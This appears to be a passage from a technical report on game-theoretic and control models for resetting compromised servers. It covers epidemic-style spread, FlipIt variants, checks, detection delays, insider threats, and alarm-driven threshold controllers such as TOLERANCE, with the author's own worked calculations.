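Cheaper resets can remove the infection but leave the departments sharing the resets unfairly. If a reset costs $75, there can be an equilibrium in which one department resets 1.5 times a day and the other only once every 1.5 days. Neither wants to change, because slowing down would bring the infection back. Omic and colleagues warn that the total cost in equilibrium may be many times the lowest possible, but they prove only an upper limit. In this example, the worst equilibrium costs about 10% more than necessary (own calculation).

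Their proof that an equilibrium always exists also has a gap, because it assumes that each further increase in an owner's cure rate reduces the risk by less than the one before. Hota and Sundaram (2018), in *Game-Theoretic Choice of Curing Rates Against Networked SIS Epidemics by Human Decision-Makers*, report that later work found this assumption false in general. They prove that an equilibrium exists in a coarser approximation, where all servers with the same number of links choose the same cure rate, as if they had a single owner.

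If every server has n links, this amounts to one defender for the whole network. That defender clears the infection if p is below 1/n and gives up if it is above. With b = nβ, the condition for clearing it is

b·kD/c < 1 (own derivation).

The ten-server company, with b = 0.4 and a break-even time of 2/3 of a day, is well below this limit. Resetting each server every 2.5 days costs $80 a day per server, while a compromised server costs $300 a day.

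Hota and Sundaram also consider people who misjudge probabilities. Experiments in behavioural economics suggest that people overweight small probabilities and underweight large ones, so a drop in probability from 100% to 99% feels bigger than it is. Owners who misjudge in this way always make some resets, however high the price, but the effect can be small. With a typical degree of misjudgement and a price twice the limit, the server is still compromised 96% of the time (own calculation from their formulas).

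When resets cost every owner the same, the owners with the most links give up on them, because their servers soon get infected again. The opposite happens if owners can buy full immunity, for example with a patch that closes the only flaw a worm uses. Hota and Sundaram (2017), in *Game-Theoretic Vaccination Against Networked SIS Epidemics and Impacts of Human Decision-Making*, find that this game has exactly one equilibrium, in which the owners with the most links buy immunity and the rest go without. The owners with the most links gain the most from immunity because their servers would otherwise be infected most of the time.

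The infection still persists in equilibrium if it would persist without any immunity, because nobody would pay for immunity against an infection that had disappeared. Suppose a thousand servers have different owners and the same number of links, with b = 0.4 and g = 0.1. Immunity costs 20% of the loss from permanent compromise. In equilibrium, about 690 owners buy it, and the other servers are compromised 20% of the time. If about 60 more owners bought it, the infection would die out and the total cost would fall by a quarter (own calculation).

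One remedy is to subsidise protection. Omic and colleagues also suggest requiring every owner to keep its probability of compromise below a fixed limit. If the limit is 25%, each server's cure rate must be three quarters of β times its number of links, so the best-connected servers must be reset most often. If one owner breaks the rule, its neighbours must reset their servers more often to comply. A company that owns all its servers avoids these problems, unless each department has its own budget for resets.

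### An attacker who chooses its route

A human intruder can choose which server to enter next, whereas a worm spreads along whatever links it finds. *FlipDyn in Graphs* (Banik, Bopardikar and Hovakimyan, 2024) extends the earlier FlipDyn game to intruders who make this choice. The state is a single position on a graph, and a move leads to a neighbouring node. As before, a player who moves alone succeeds, but if both players move to different nodes, their moves cancel. Each node has its own cost to the defender, and the game ends after a fixed number of steps.

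The solution works backwards from the last step. Once the value of every node at the next step is known, the current step is a matrix game, and a linear program gives each player's best probabilities. Banik and colleagues derive explicit formulas, under simple assumptions about costs, for a chain of nodes where the attacker tries to move up and the defender tries to push it back. If being one node higher is worth more than either player's cost of moving, the probabilities at the bottom of the chain are the same as in the original game, with V as the value of that one node.

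A defender can therefore use the game to work out when to act and how much each position is worth, but not to find a long-run compromise fraction. The game ends after a fixed time, and the players' probabilities can change from step to step. It has only one position per graph, so it doesn't show how many servers are compromised unless each node represents a count of them. In a chain of such nodes, each step up would add one compromised server, but every step would reduce the attacker's payoff, whereas a worm's spread doesn't.

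### Outside attacks and the cost of deterrence

Below the threshold for spread, an infection dies out whatever the attacker's rewards, because a worm doesn't respond to incentives. Once it has gone, the company can stop its resets until the next infection arrives. But in the takeover games, the attacker can always come back, and the cost ratio κ determines how much of the time it has control.

Most companies face both. Suppose outsiders also break into each clean server at rate a. In the long run,

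(a + bρ)(1 − ρ) = gρ.

If a is above zero, ρ = 0 does not solve this equation, so outside attacks keep some servers compromised even below the threshold for spread. The table uses b = 0.4 and one outside break-in per clean server every 100 days, so a = 0.01. The last column gives the exact average for ten servers, without the mean-field approximation. All entries were calculated for this report.

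| Cure rate g | ρ, spread only | ρ, outside attacks only | ρ, both | ρ, both, exact for ten servers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 75% | 9% | 76% | 75% |
| 0.3 | 25% | 3% | 31% | 18% |
| 0.4 | 0% | 2% | 15% | 9% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 2% | 7% | 5% |
| 1.0 | 0% | 1% | 2% | 2% |

At a cure rate of 0.5, the spread would die out without outside attacks, and outside attacks alone would compromise 2% of the servers. Together they compromise 5% to 7%, because each break-in starts a short chain of infections. The compromised share now falls gradually as the cure rate rises, rather than dropping to zero at a sharp threshold.

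Epidemiologists call the outside source spontaneous infection or self-infection. *Effective dimensional reduction of complex systems based on tensor networks* (2024) notes that exact solutions are known only for very symmetric networks, such as the fully linked one in the table. According to *Epidemic Thresholds with External Agents* (2013), a weak outside source leaves the threshold unchanged, but a strong enough one can shift it even when its targets are random, so an attacker can do harm without a map of the network.

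If the outside attacker responds to costs, the defender can try to deter it, but spread makes this more expensive (own derivation). Suppose g is above b. A compromised server infects up to b/g others on average before its reset, so one takeover leads to at most g/(g − b) compromised servers in total, including the first. Each stays compromised for 1/g days. The attacker therefore gets at most 1/(g − b) days of control for the price of one takeover, and attacking doesn't pay if

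g > b + r/kA.

The first term is the reset rate needed to stop the spread, and the second is the extra rate needed to deter the attacker. Without spread, the company could deter this attacker by resetting each server at random times, every 8 days on average, at a cost of $25 a day per server. With b = 0.4, it has to reset each server every 1.9 days on average, which costs $105 a day per server.

If g is below b, the takeover cost hardly matters in a large network. Take a thousand servers with b = 0.4 and g = 0.3. A single takeover has a one-in-four chance of starting a lasting infection, so the attacker needs four attempts on average, which cost $1,600 in total. It then controls about 250 servers, which earn it $12,500 a day. Making takeovers ten times as expensive would delay its profit by only about a day. The company would do better to slow the spread, for example by removing links between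 servers or giving each one a different administrator password. Each 0.1 reduction in b also saves the company $20 a day per server in deterrent resets.

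## What if the defender cannot see which parts are compromised?

Against a spreading infection, resetting only the compromised servers can have the same effect on ρ as resetting every server at random times, but its success is limited by how well the company detects intruders. Resetting servers on a timetable can keep most of them clean even if the company never detects an intruder.

### Four meanings of detection

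People use "detection" to mean four different things. A company may notice that somebody has broken in, for example because its customer data turn up for sale. It may know which server is compromised. It may act before the intruder gets what they came for. And it may remove the intruder completely, including any hidden account they left for a later return.

Let q be the detection probability, the chance per day that the company notices a given compromised server. If it resets a server only after such a discovery, the daily chance d of restoring a compromised server is at most q. Since ρ = a/(a + d) falls as d rises,

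ρ ≥ a/(a + q).

With a = 0.2, this lower limit is 0.29 for q = 0.5, 0.80 for q = 0.05 and 1 for q = 0. The company reaches the limit only if it also gets the other three things right. The next table shows the results for q = 0.5 when just one of the three goes wrong (own calculation).

| What goes wrong | ρ |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.29 |
| The alarm doesn't show which of the ten servers is compromised, so the company resets one at random | about 0.45 |
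| The reset comes five days after the alarm | 0.58 |
| Half of the resets fail to remove the intruder | 0.44 |

Failures add up. If resets come five days late and half of them fail, ρ is 0.74.

Banik and Bopardikar assume that the defender always knows who has control, and they leave the case of indirect evidence to later work. In their equilibrium, the defender needs this knowledge to choose its probability of moving. In FlipIt, the defender sees nothing until it moves. As *Game-Theoretic Cybersecurity* (2024) points out, real defenders are often between these extremes, with noisy information from logs and intrusion detection systems.

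### What a timetable can replace

Suppose the company makes blind resets, choosing each server with probability s every day. Then d = s and

ρ = a/(a + s).

ρ no longer depends on the detection probability q, so it stays below 1 even if q is zero. With s = 0.5, ρ is 0.29, the same as with detection at q = 0.5.

The difference is in the cost. At $200 per reset, the blind programme costs $100 a day per server. A company that resets a server only after discovering an intrusion does so every seven days and pays about $29 a day. The blind programme spends the other $71 on wiping clean servers. In general, blind resets cost 1/ρ times as much as resets of known intrusions, so the waste is greatest when compromise is rare (own derivation).

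The two methods also work together. If the company detects only 5% of compromises a day, adding a blind reset every ten days on average lowers ρ from 0.80 to 0.58. With a timetable, the company doesn't need to notice a compromise or know which server it affects, but it may still act too late or fail to remove the intruder completely.

### When is it worth looking before resetting?

A company can also pay to find out whether a server is compromised, for example by having specialists examine it. Pham and Cid added this option to FlipIt in *Are We Compromised?* (2012). In their version, a player checks at regular intervals who has control, and moves only if it has lost control.

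A check followed by a reset where necessary leaves the server in the same state as a blind reset at the same moment. Both players' shares of control are therefore the same as in the periodic game, and only the defender's costs change. Let u be the cost of a check and tD the cost of a reset, both in days of control. If the defender acts α times a day and the attacker β times, with α at least as large as β, the defender's score is

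1 − β/(2α) − tD·α with blind resets,

1 − β/(2α) − u·α − tD·β with checks.

The checking defender pays for only as many resets as there are takeovers. Pham and Cid prove three results about the better choice:

- If a check costs at most a quarter of a reset, checking is at least as good as resetting blindly.
- If a check costs as much as a reset or more, checking is never better.
- In between, checking is better only if the attacker's rate β is at most 2(√tD − √u)²/tD².

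For the company, whose resets cost $200, the limits are $50 and $200. A $100 check is worth buying if attacks come less often than once every 3.9 days (own calculation). When attacks are rare, most blind resets are wasted, so a check usually saves the cost of a reset. Checks are less useful when attacks are frequent, because they mostly confirm that a reset is necessary.

Cheap checks also lower ρ, because the defender can afford to act more often. Suppose the attacker strikes every 32 days. With blind resets, the company's best interval is 6.5 days, which gives a ρ of 10% and a net payoff of $239 a day. With $50 checks, the best interval is 3.3 days, which lowers ρ to 5% and raises the net payoff to $263 a day (own calculation).

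The gain is much larger when resets are expensive and the attacker adjusts its rate. If the attacker can't check, the periodic game with a checking defender has an equilibrium in which the cost of a check takes the place of the cost of a reset:

ρ = u/(2tA), where tA is the takeover cost in days of control (own derivation).

In this equilibrium, the company checks each server every 16 days and the attacker strikes every 768 days. The table compares this equilibrium with the one for blind resets, using the company's usual figures and a cost of $50 per check (own calculation).

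| Reset cost | ρ, blind resets | Net payoff per day | ρ, checks | Net payoff per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $200 | 0.04 | $275 | 0.01 | $293 |
| $1,200 | 0.25 | $150 | 0.01 | $292 |
| $4,800 | 0.75 | $0 | 0.01 | $287 |
| $24,000 | 0.95 | $0 | 0.01 | $262 |

A production server that costs $24,000 to reinstall is practically impossible to defend if the company must reinstall it without knowing whether it is compromised. With reliable checks, the company has to reinstall it only once every two years.

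Attackers can check too, often for almost nothing. An attacker whose checks cost less than a quarter of a takeover, here $100, gains by leaving the equilibrium in the table and checking often (own derivation). Pham and Cid prove that the game has no equilibrium in fixed rates when both players use checks. They conclude that a defender has to keep watching how often attacks occur and adapt.

The defender can avoid this problem by committing to a schedule. By their formula, acting every 8 days deters even an attacker whose checks are free. If the company acts by checking, this costs $6.25 a day per server (own calculation), however expensive a reset is, because a deterred attacker never makes one necessary. But the attacker must believe that the company would reset a server it found compromised, and a $24,000 reset pays for itself only if the server then stays clean for at least 80 days.

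A check shows the defender the state of only one server. In *PoolFlip* (2025), a simulated contest for training learning programs, a player can do nothing, check one resource or take over one resource at each step, and a check also shows when control recently changed. A team that can check only one server a day checks each of ten servers once every ten days, which is too seldom to deter an attacker with free checks.

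### When checks miss the intruder

So far, a check always gave the right answer. Pham and Cid also let the defender's check find a compromise only with probability p. There are no false alarms, but a missed compromise stays hidden from every later check until the attacker next touches the server. The defender's share of control is then p times what it would be with perfect checks, so

ρ ≥ 1 − p,

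however often the defender looks. With p = 0.9, at least 10% of server time is lost, more than the 4% that the company loses in the equilibrium with blind resets.

This failure differs from a low q. In the two-state model, every day brings a new chance of discovering a compromise, but a scanner that doesn't recognise the intruder's software will miss it every time it runs.

The condition for checking also becomes stricter. Checking is guaranteed to be at least as good as blind resets if u is at most p·tD/4 and attacks are frequent enough. With p = 0.9, a check may cost the company up to $45, and attacks must come at least once every 27 days (own calculation). Rare attacks, which previously favoured checking, can now favour blind resets because a missed intruder stays longer.

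This version still favours the defender, because the attacker keeps returning on schedule and exposes itself each time. A cleverer attacker would leave the server alone once a check had missed it. With p = 0.9, it needs ten takeovers on average for one to be missed. They cost $4,000, which it earns back within 80 days, and it then keeps the server permanently, so checks alone no longer deter it. The company can restore deterrence by adding occasional blind resets. If the attacker can't see the timetable, checks every 8 days and a blind reset every 88 days are enough, at about $8.50 a day (own derivation).

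Better checks usually cost more. In Pham and Cid's formula, each extra dollar spent on a check raises p by less than the one before. If a check that finds half of all compromises costs more than a quarter as much as a reset, no level of spending meets their cost condition. They advise companies to simplify their systems as well as hire good people, because a simpler system is easier to examine.

When the defender discovers a takeover, it can also make the next one harder. If more spending always raises the attacker's cost in proportion, the defender does best to spend enough after the first discovery to end the contest. But if each discovery reveals only one weakness, the defender may have to learn from several attacks. Suppose the attacker expects to make $1,000 from its first attack, and no single repair can raise the cost of an attack by more than $300. Then at least four attacks succeed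 before the attacker gives up (own calculation from their theorem).

### Attackers who gain ground gradually

An intruder may profit before it has full control, and may keep some of its gains after a reset. *FlipLeakage* (Farhang and Grossklags, 2016) models both possibilities. The attacker sees each reset and immediately starts again. Its hold on the system grows steadily until it controls everything, which takes a random time. It then also collects a one-off reward, for example because it now has the key to messages it copied earlier. A reset leaves it with a random share of its hold, half on average, and doesn't undo any leak.

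The defender never sees an attack and resets at regular intervals. In one of the paper's examples, the attacker needs 3.3 time units on average to take over the whole system. If each reset lowers the defender's payoff by the value of 0.2 time units of full control, the best interval is 0.87 time units. The attacker then holds 40% of the system on average, and holds all of it 12% of the time. If each reset lowers the payoff by twice as much, the best interval is 1.47 time units and the attacker's average share rises to 53%. The shares are our own calculations from the paper's payoffs.

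Resetting is worthwhile in this model if a reset costs less than about 28% of what control is worth over the attacker's average time to full compromise. In the example, that threshold is 0.92 (own calculation). Farhang and Grossklags report that the defender already gives up at a cost of 0.7, but under their payoff formula, the defender would still earn 0.06 per unit of time at that cost by resetting every three time units. If attacking is too expensive, there is no equilibrium in fixed strategies, for the same reason as in the slow-takeover model of Laszka and colleagues.

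The defender is assumed to know how fast the attacker works on average. Suppose the defender is wrong, and the attacker needs only one time unit instead of 3.3. The attacker then holds 70% of the system on average instead of 40%, so the defender greatly overestimates how much of its system is safe. The mistake hardly affects the schedule, because the best interval against the faster attacker is 0.82, close to the 0.87 already in use (own calculation).

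The model also understates the danger from footholds that survive a reset. It assumes that what the attacker keeps depends only on how far it could get in one interval from scratch, so footholds never build up over several intervals. Suppose an attacker needs ten days to take over the whole system and loses half of what it holds at each reset, and the defender resets every six days. In the model, the attacker never controls more than 60% of the system. If footholds did build up, it would control 60% before the first reset, 90% before the second, and the whole system before the third (own derivation). A company that can't see what a reset has left behind may therefore need an occasional, more thorough clean-up in addition to its regular resets.

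### Protection, detection and reaction times

*When to Invest in Security?* (Farhang and Grossklags, 2017) presents a second model, which is about acting in time and is based on three delays. Protection time is how long an attack takes to succeed, detection time is how long a check takes to find a completed compromise, and reaction time is how long the reset takes after that. Both players act at regular intervals, and a check that starts while an attack is still in progress finds nothing.

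If the defender checks often enough to find every attack before the next one begins, then

ρ = (half the check interval + detection time + reaction time)/(attack interval).

Suppose attacks begin every 32 days and take one day to succeed, while the company checks every four days, needs two days to find the intruder and one day to remove it. Then ρ is 5/32, or 16%. Continuous checking would only lower it to 9%, because finding and removing the intruder still takes three days (own calculation). The protection time, meaning the time an attack takes to succeed, doesn't appear in the formula, because a slower attack delays the takeover but doesn't change the average time from takeover to the next check.

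With rare checks, it is the other way round. If the check interval is longer than the attack interval and all three delays together, the defender's share of control is

(half the attack interval + protection time)/(check interval).

Faster detection and reaction no longer help, because the attacker returns before the next check. The defender can increase its share only by slowing attacks or checking more often.

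Defending with such rare checks is worthwhile only if half the attack interval plus the protection time is worth more than one check and one reset (own derivation). Farhang and Grossklags's example equilibrium does not meet this condition. The attacker holds the system 64% of the time and the defender's net payoff is −0.16, so the defender would do better to give up. Their calculation of the defender's best reply leaves out the option of giving up.

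The model assumes that the three delays are fixed and known, and that the first check after a successful attack always finds it. To see how long discovery takes in practice, Farhang and Grossklags searched the VERIS Community Database, a collection of 5,856 publicly reported incidents up to 2016. It contained 1,795 cases of hacking or malicious software, but only 150 gave an exact discovery time. The average was 198 days, with a range from ten hours to six years. Containment took about ten days on average in the 58 cases with usable figures, although many of the people reporting seem to have counted only the recovery time.

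An average detection delay of 198 days makes a defence based on detection alone very weak. If a clean server is compromised after 192 days on average, as with the company's attacker in the periodic equilibrium, and the intruder stays for 198, ρ is 0.51. Blind resets every 16 days gave 0.04 (own calculation). The true average delay may be longer, because the reported average leaves out breaches that nobody has discovered.

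The distribution also suggests that a single daily q is too simple. Defenders found 23% of the intrusions within 20 days, but they would have found only 10% if the daily chance were constant and the average detection time were the same (own calculation). They found some intrusions quickly and missed others for years, which is closer to the persistent misses in Pham and Cid's game. These figures are only a rough guide because the cases are few, all were volunteered, and none is later than 2016.

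### An insider with unknown motives

An employee who misuses a legitimate account is especially hard to detect. In BG-FlipIn, Jiao and colleagues model three kinds of insider. A malicious insider steals for personal gain, a corrupt one works for payment from the attacker, and an inadvertent one leaks information by mistake. The defender knows how likely each kind is and everyone's costs, but not which kind it employs.

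A malicious insider can make the company worse off when resets get cheaper. The insider profits only from what the outside attacker hasn't already taken, so it has more to gain when the system is cleaner. Suppose it steals only if the server is clean more than 80% of the time, and can then take up to 30% of the value. With resets at $1,200, the server is clean 75% of the time, the insider does nothing and the company nets $150 a day. If resets fall to $600, the insider starts stealing and the company nets only $135 (own calculation from the paper's formulas). A corrupt insider always takes part, because the attacker pays it more than its effort costs.

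Jiao and colleagues compare a plan based on the probabilities of the three kinds of insider with plans made for a single kind. They ran a cloud service 36 times while the kind of insider kept changing. When the specific plan matched the actual insider in only a quarter of the runs, the defender's total payoff was 8.70 with the probability-based plan and 5.28 with the specific one.

The defender resets at the same rate under both plans, so the apparent benefit of planning for uncertainty does not come from how often it resets. The test also switches the attacker's plan. In the runs planned for malicious or corrupt insiders, the attacker strikes only a quarter as often under the probability-based plan, though the paper's payoffs give it no reason to slow down. The condition for the insider to stay idle contains a sign error, and with the correct sign the insider in this test would steal as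 much as it could (own calculation).

The paper's claim that the probability of an inadvertent insider doesn't matter is also doubtful. It depends on assuming the same level of theft or leakage for all three kinds, but a real insider who steals on purpose would choose how much to steal.

Under the equilibrium formulas, a company that can't identify the insider can keep resetting every 16 days, whatever kind of insider it employs, as long as the effective cost ratio κ/(1 − g) stays below 1 (own derivation). Here g is the share the insider takes. If the ratio is above 1, the timetable depends on g. With κ = 0.8, the ratio exceeds 1 when g is more than 20%.

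## How well can noisy alarms guide the defender?

Most companies run software that watches their servers all day and raises an alarm when something looks suspicious, such as hundreds of failed logins in a minute. This lets them find an intruder without waiting for a formal check. Once the software is running, alarms are almost free, but they miss some intrusions and go off on clean servers. Used well, noisy alarms can cut the cost of defence by more than half, but only while attacks look the way the defender expects.

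### From an alarm to a probability

Suppose the company thinks that a server is compromised with probability 0.10. On any given day, the alarm goes off with probability 0.70 if the server is compromised and 0.07 if it is clean. Out of 1,000 such servers, 100 are compromised, and 70 of them raise an alarm. Of the 900 clean ones, 63 do. By Bayes' rule, the probability of compromise after an alarm is therefore

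(0.10 × 0.70)/(0.10 × 0.70 + 0.90 × 0.07) = 0.070/0.133 ≈ 0.53.

An alarm is ten times as likely on a compromised server as on a clean one, but nearly half of alarms are false because clean servers are much more common. If a day passes without an alarm, the probability that the server is compromised falls from 0.10 to 0.03.

This running probability, called the *belief state* or belief, is the chance that the server is compromised, given every alarm and reset so far. Each day, the company adds the chance of a new takeover, then applies Bayes' rule to that day's alarm or silence. A reset returns the belief to zero. If a clean server is taken over with probability 1% a day, an alarm on the first day after a reset raises the belief to only 9%. The chance of a new takeover brings it to 10% the next day, as in the example, and a second alarm raises it to 53% (own calculation). The company can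 forget the individual alarms because the belief includes all the information they give about the server's present state.

### When to reset

A reset costs the same whatever probability the defender assigns to the system being compromised, but the expected cost of waiting rises with that probability. So it often makes sense for the defender to reset once the probability passes a threshold.

For the ten-server company, a compromised server loses $300 a day and a reset costs $200. If the company waits and the server is compromised, it loses $300 the next day and still has to pay for the reset. If the intruder were certain to be found after one more day, the expected cost of waiting would be $500 times the company's belief that the server is compromised, so it should reset when that belief is above 0.4. But the alarm may miss the intruder again, so the best threshold is lower, at about 0.3,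 which means resetting after roughly two alarms within three days. The table compares this rule with two simpler ones, for an attacker who takes over a clean server with probability 1% a day whatever the company does (own calculation).

| Rule | ρ | Days between resets | Losses and resets per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind reset every 12 days | 6% | 12 | $35 |
| Reset after every alarm | 1.4% | 13 | $20 |
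| Reset when the belief passes 0.3 | 3% | about 55 | $12 |

The threshold rule is the cheapest, but it doesn't give the lowest ρ. It lets an intruder stay for about three days on average to avoid wiping servers after false alarms. A company that wants a lower ρ can use a lower threshold and pay for more resets.

### TOLERANCE: a service that resets its own servers

*Intrusion Tolerance for Networked Systems through Two-Level Feedback Control* (Hammar and Stadler, 2024) applies this idea to a web service that runs as several identical copies, each on its own node. A protocol makes the copies agree on every answer. Clients get correct answers as long as at most f nodes are compromised or crashed at once. If up to k nodes may be reset at the same time, the service needs at least 2f + 1 + k nodes.

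The TOLERANCE system makes decisions at two levels. Each node has a controller that counts alerts from an intrusion detection program, updates its estimate of the probability that the node is compromised, and decides whether to reset the node. A system controller collects these estimates and decides whether to add another node. Both kinds of controller must be out of the attacker's reach. Each node's controller runs in a protected area that may crash but that the attacker can't enter.

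In the model, a node is healthy, compromised or crashed. At each step, a healthy node is compromised with a fixed probability, and a software update may remove an intruder by chance. The defender loses 1 for each reset and η for each step a node spends compromised without a reset, with η set to 2 in the experiments. The defender can also require a reset after a fixed number of steps, regardless of the alerts.

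Finding the best rule from noisy observations is a *partially observable Markov decision process* (POMDP), which is extremely hard to solve in general. Hammar and Stadler prove that in their model a threshold rule is optimal under these assumptions:

- Takeovers, crashes and updates all have probabilities strictly between 0 and 1, and the chances of a takeover and of an update add up to at most 1.
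- A compromised node is sufficiently more likely to crash than a healthy one.
- Any number of alerts can occur on a healthy node and on a compromised one.
- The more alerts there are, the more strongly they point to a compromise.

The last assumption is the most likely to fail. An intruder who switches off part of the logging makes a compromised node produce fewer alerts than a healthy one, so a drop in alerts becomes the warning sign. Hammar and Stadler say that a threshold rule may still be close to optimal in such cases, but is not guaranteed to be.

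If the node also has scheduled resets, the threshold rises as the next one approaches, because an extra reset just before a scheduled one adds little clean time. Without a schedule, the threshold is constant, so the designer only has to find one number. Three of the four search methods that Hammar and Stadler tried found thresholds with an average cost of 0.15 or 0.16 per step. A general learning algorithm that didn't use the theorem reached 0.21, and an exact method hadn't finished after 10,000 minutes, about a week.

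The system controller must keep the service available for a required share of the time with as few nodes as possible. Its best strategy is a random mixture of two threshold rules, each of which adds a node when the estimated number of healthy nodes is too low. Mixing helps because one threshold may fall just short of the availability target while the next overshoots it. The theorem behind this result assumes that the target is achievable, that the number of healthy nodes can change from any value to any other in one step, and that having more healthy nodes now makes having more later more likely. It also needs a technical condition on how adding a node changes these chances. A linear program computes the strategy, and solving it took less than two minutes for systems of up to 2,048 nodes.

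### Ten intrusions on a test network

Hammar and Stadler ran TOLERANCE on 13 physical servers. The copies of the service had different weaknesses, and the attacker had ten matching types of intrusion, from guessing weak passwords to exploiting published software flaws. After taking over a copy, the attacker had it cooperate, stay silent or send random messages. Each step lasted a minute. Hammar and Stadler first collected 25,000 samples to learn what alerts look like with and without an intruder.

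The table compares the results of TOLERANCE with those of three strategies from existing systems, for a service that starts with three nodes and tolerates the loss of one. The first strategy never resets nodes, and the second resets them on a timetable. The third also resets them on a timetable, but adds a node when the number of alerts is at least twice its average.

| Strategy | Availability | Minutes from takeover to reset | Resets per node per minute |
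|---|---|---|---|
| TOLERANCE | 99% | 1.4 | 0.09 |
| Timetable, every 15 minutes | 97% | 6.1 | 0.065 |
| Timetable, every 25 minutes | 93% | 8.6 | 0.04 |
| Timetable every 15 minutes, with added nodes | 95% | 5.4 | 0.05 |
| Timetable every 25 minutes, with added nodes | 94% | 6.6 | 0.03 |
| No resets | 8% | never | 0 |

TOLERANCE finds intruders several times faster than scheduled resets do, but the gain in availability is smaller. Spare nodes and good alarms are partly substitutes, so this gain almost disappears when the service starts with nine nodes, where a reset every 25 minutes already gives 98% availability.

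TOLERANCE also resets nodes more often than either timetable in the table, so its total cost is lower only if the shorter intrusions make up for the extra resets. Hammar and Stadler give no total cost for these runs. With their cost weights, TOLERANCE has a lower total cost than the 15-minute timetable if attackers take over a given node more often than about once every six hours (own calculation). Takeovers in the test were probably more frequent than that, but most companies face far fewer. With rarer attacks, the controllers would use different beliefs and a different threshold, so the test doesn't show how much TOLERANCE would reduce the total cost.

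The measured availability of 97% is also hard to reconcile with the listed takeover probability of 10% per minute. At that rate, three independent nodes on the 15-minute timetable would keep the service available only about half the time (own calculation). Nodes in the test were probably taken over less often, which would make the defender's task easier than the listed figures imply.

### Servers that fail together

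TOLERANCE treats takeovers of different nodes as independent. But if two nodes share the same flaw, an alarm on one is also evidence about the other. The defender must then track the probability of every combination of clean and compromised nodes, and fifty nodes have over a thousand trillion combinations.

*Recovery Control in Replicated Systems through Autonomous Multiagent Rollout* (Hammar and Li, 2026) studies servers that depend on one another. Each server fails with a base probability of 5% per step, plus another 5% for every failed server on which it depends, so a server that depends on four failed servers has a 25% risk. The penalty is 1 for resetting a clean server and 0.2 per step for leaving a failed one alone. A further penalty applies whenever the number of servers that have failed or are being reset exceeds what the service can tolerate. The right decision for one server therefore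 depends on the others, since resetting too many at once can interrupt the service.

The method starts from a simple rule: reset a server when the estimated probability that it is compromised exceeds 0.9. *Rollout* improves on this rule by simulating both resetting and waiting before each decision, assuming that the simple rule is applied to every server afterwards, and picking the option with the better simulated outcome. Deciding for ten servers jointly would require comparing 1,024 combinations. *Multiagent rollout* decides for one server at a time, taking the earlier choices into account, so it compares only 20 options. A third version decides for all servers at the same time, using predictions of the other servers' actions for each decision.

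Multiagent rollout is guaranteed not to do worse than the simple rule by more than a certain error. Parallel rollout has no such guarantee, and its success depends on the predictions of the other servers' choices. In simulations with 70 servers and a high penalty for interruptions, the simple rule scored 413, where lower is better. Parallel rollout scored 591 when the other servers were predicted to follow the simple rule, because that prediction was wrong. With a neural network trained to predict their choices, it did better than the simple rule.

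The gains were largest in small systems. With seven servers and the high penalty, rollout over all joint decisions reduced the cost from 289 to 87, and with 15 servers multiagent rollout reduced it from 311 to 179. With 30 servers and a low penalty, multiagent rollout reduced the cost by only about 8%.

Hammar and Li also ran ten real copies of a service on a test network, with simulated cyberattacks, power cuts and network failures. The cost was 146 with multiagent rollout, 173 with the parallel version and 209 with the simple rule. Multiagent rollout reset a failed server after an average of 1.3 steps (each lasting 30 seconds), compared with 15.1 steps for a timetable that resets each server every 20 steps. With 50 copies, only the parallel version was fast enough to run, and its cost was up to 45% lower than that of a timetable.

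Part of the advantage over the simple rule may come from that rule's high threshold. With these costs, even a defender who looks only one step ahead and ignores all other servers should reset at a belief of 0.83, and one who looks further ahead should reset earlier (own derivation). A comparison with the best single threshold would show how much of the advantage comes from coordination. The failures are also random, and no attacker reacts to the resets.

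### An attacker who raises false alarms

A fixed threshold rule lets an attacker do harm without getting in. If the company resets a server after two alarms in a row, an attacker who triggers one alarm a day makes it reset the server every second day, which costs the company $100 a day (own calculation). Hammar and Stadler acknowledge this weakness and leave it for a game-theoretic model to address.

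Hammar's doctoral thesis, *Optimal Security Response to Network Intrusions in IT Systems* (2024), develops that model as a two-level game. At the level of a single node, the controller chooses at each step whether to reset the node or wait, and the attacker chooses whether to attack or raise a false alarm. If the controller waits, an attack on a healthy node succeeds with a fixed probability. The controller tries to minimize the cost of compromise and resets, and the attacker tries to maximize it. At the upper level, the system controller tries to keep enough nodes running at the lowest cost while the attacker works against it.

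In the original TOLERANCE model, the number of alerts depends on whether the node is compromised, while in the game it depends on what the attacker did in the previous step. The number of alerts can take finitely many values, and the controller knows how likely each value is after an attack and after a false alarm. Hammar also assumes that the attacker sees the node's true state, the controller's actions and the same alerts as the controller. The attacker can therefore work out the controller's belief and choose its moves accordingly. This assumption fits an insider well and is cautious for any other attacker, since defenders rarely know how much an attacker can see.

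The controller can no longer compute its belief from the alerts alone, because what an alert means depends on the attacker's strategy. In the Bayes example, suppose the attacker triggers so many false alarms that clean servers raise one on 70% of days, as often as compromised servers do. An alarm then leaves the belief unchanged at 0.10.

If the controller expected only false alarms, it would ignore them all, and the attacker would gain by attacking. If it reset after every alarm, the attacker could easily force costly resets by triggering false alarms. In equilibrium, either player may therefore have to choose at random (own derivation). A threshold can still describe the controller's best response to a particular attack strategy. But a threshold computed for attacks at a fixed rate, as in the control version, isn't safe once the attacker knows it.

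The game does not model an attacker who does nothing. Every step is either an attack or a false alarm, so an intruder who already has control can't stay inactive. Since a long intrusion depends on staying hidden, this omission probably makes the alerts more informative than they would be in practice.

The thesis also shows why a node that may crash can be treated like a player who discounts the future. If a node crashes with probability 2% per step, a cost one step ahead counts for 98% of the same cost now, because there is a 2% chance that the node will have crashed by then. The expected total cost until the crash therefore equals a discounted cost over an endless game.

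### Thresholds on both sides

In *Adaptive Learning for Moving Target defence* (Datar and Dujardin, 2025), the attacker can wait. Moving target defence means changing a system regularly so that what an attacker has learned about it goes out of date. Here the defender reinstalls a single system. At each step, the attacker can probe the system at a cost. A probe may give the attacker control, which is worth 1 per step to whichever player has it. The defender notices a probe with probability 1 − ν and never sees a false alarm. As in Hammar's game, the attacker knows the defender's belief.

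Datar and Dujardin prove that each player's best response to a fixed strategy of the other is a threshold rule. The defender resets the system when it is confident enough that the attacker has control. The attacker probes only when it doesn't have control, and stops probing when the defender strongly believes that it does, because a reset would probably undo its work.

To compute an equilibrium, they let the two players take turns improving their thresholds by trial and error. They varied the cost of a reset from 0.1 to 1, with three different costs for a probe:

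- At 0.01 per probe, more expensive resets raise the defender's threshold, and the attacker's threshold stays the same.
- At 0.05, both thresholds rise with the cost of a reset. When resets are very cheap, the attacker never probes.
- At 0.1, the attacker stays away over a wider range of reset costs.

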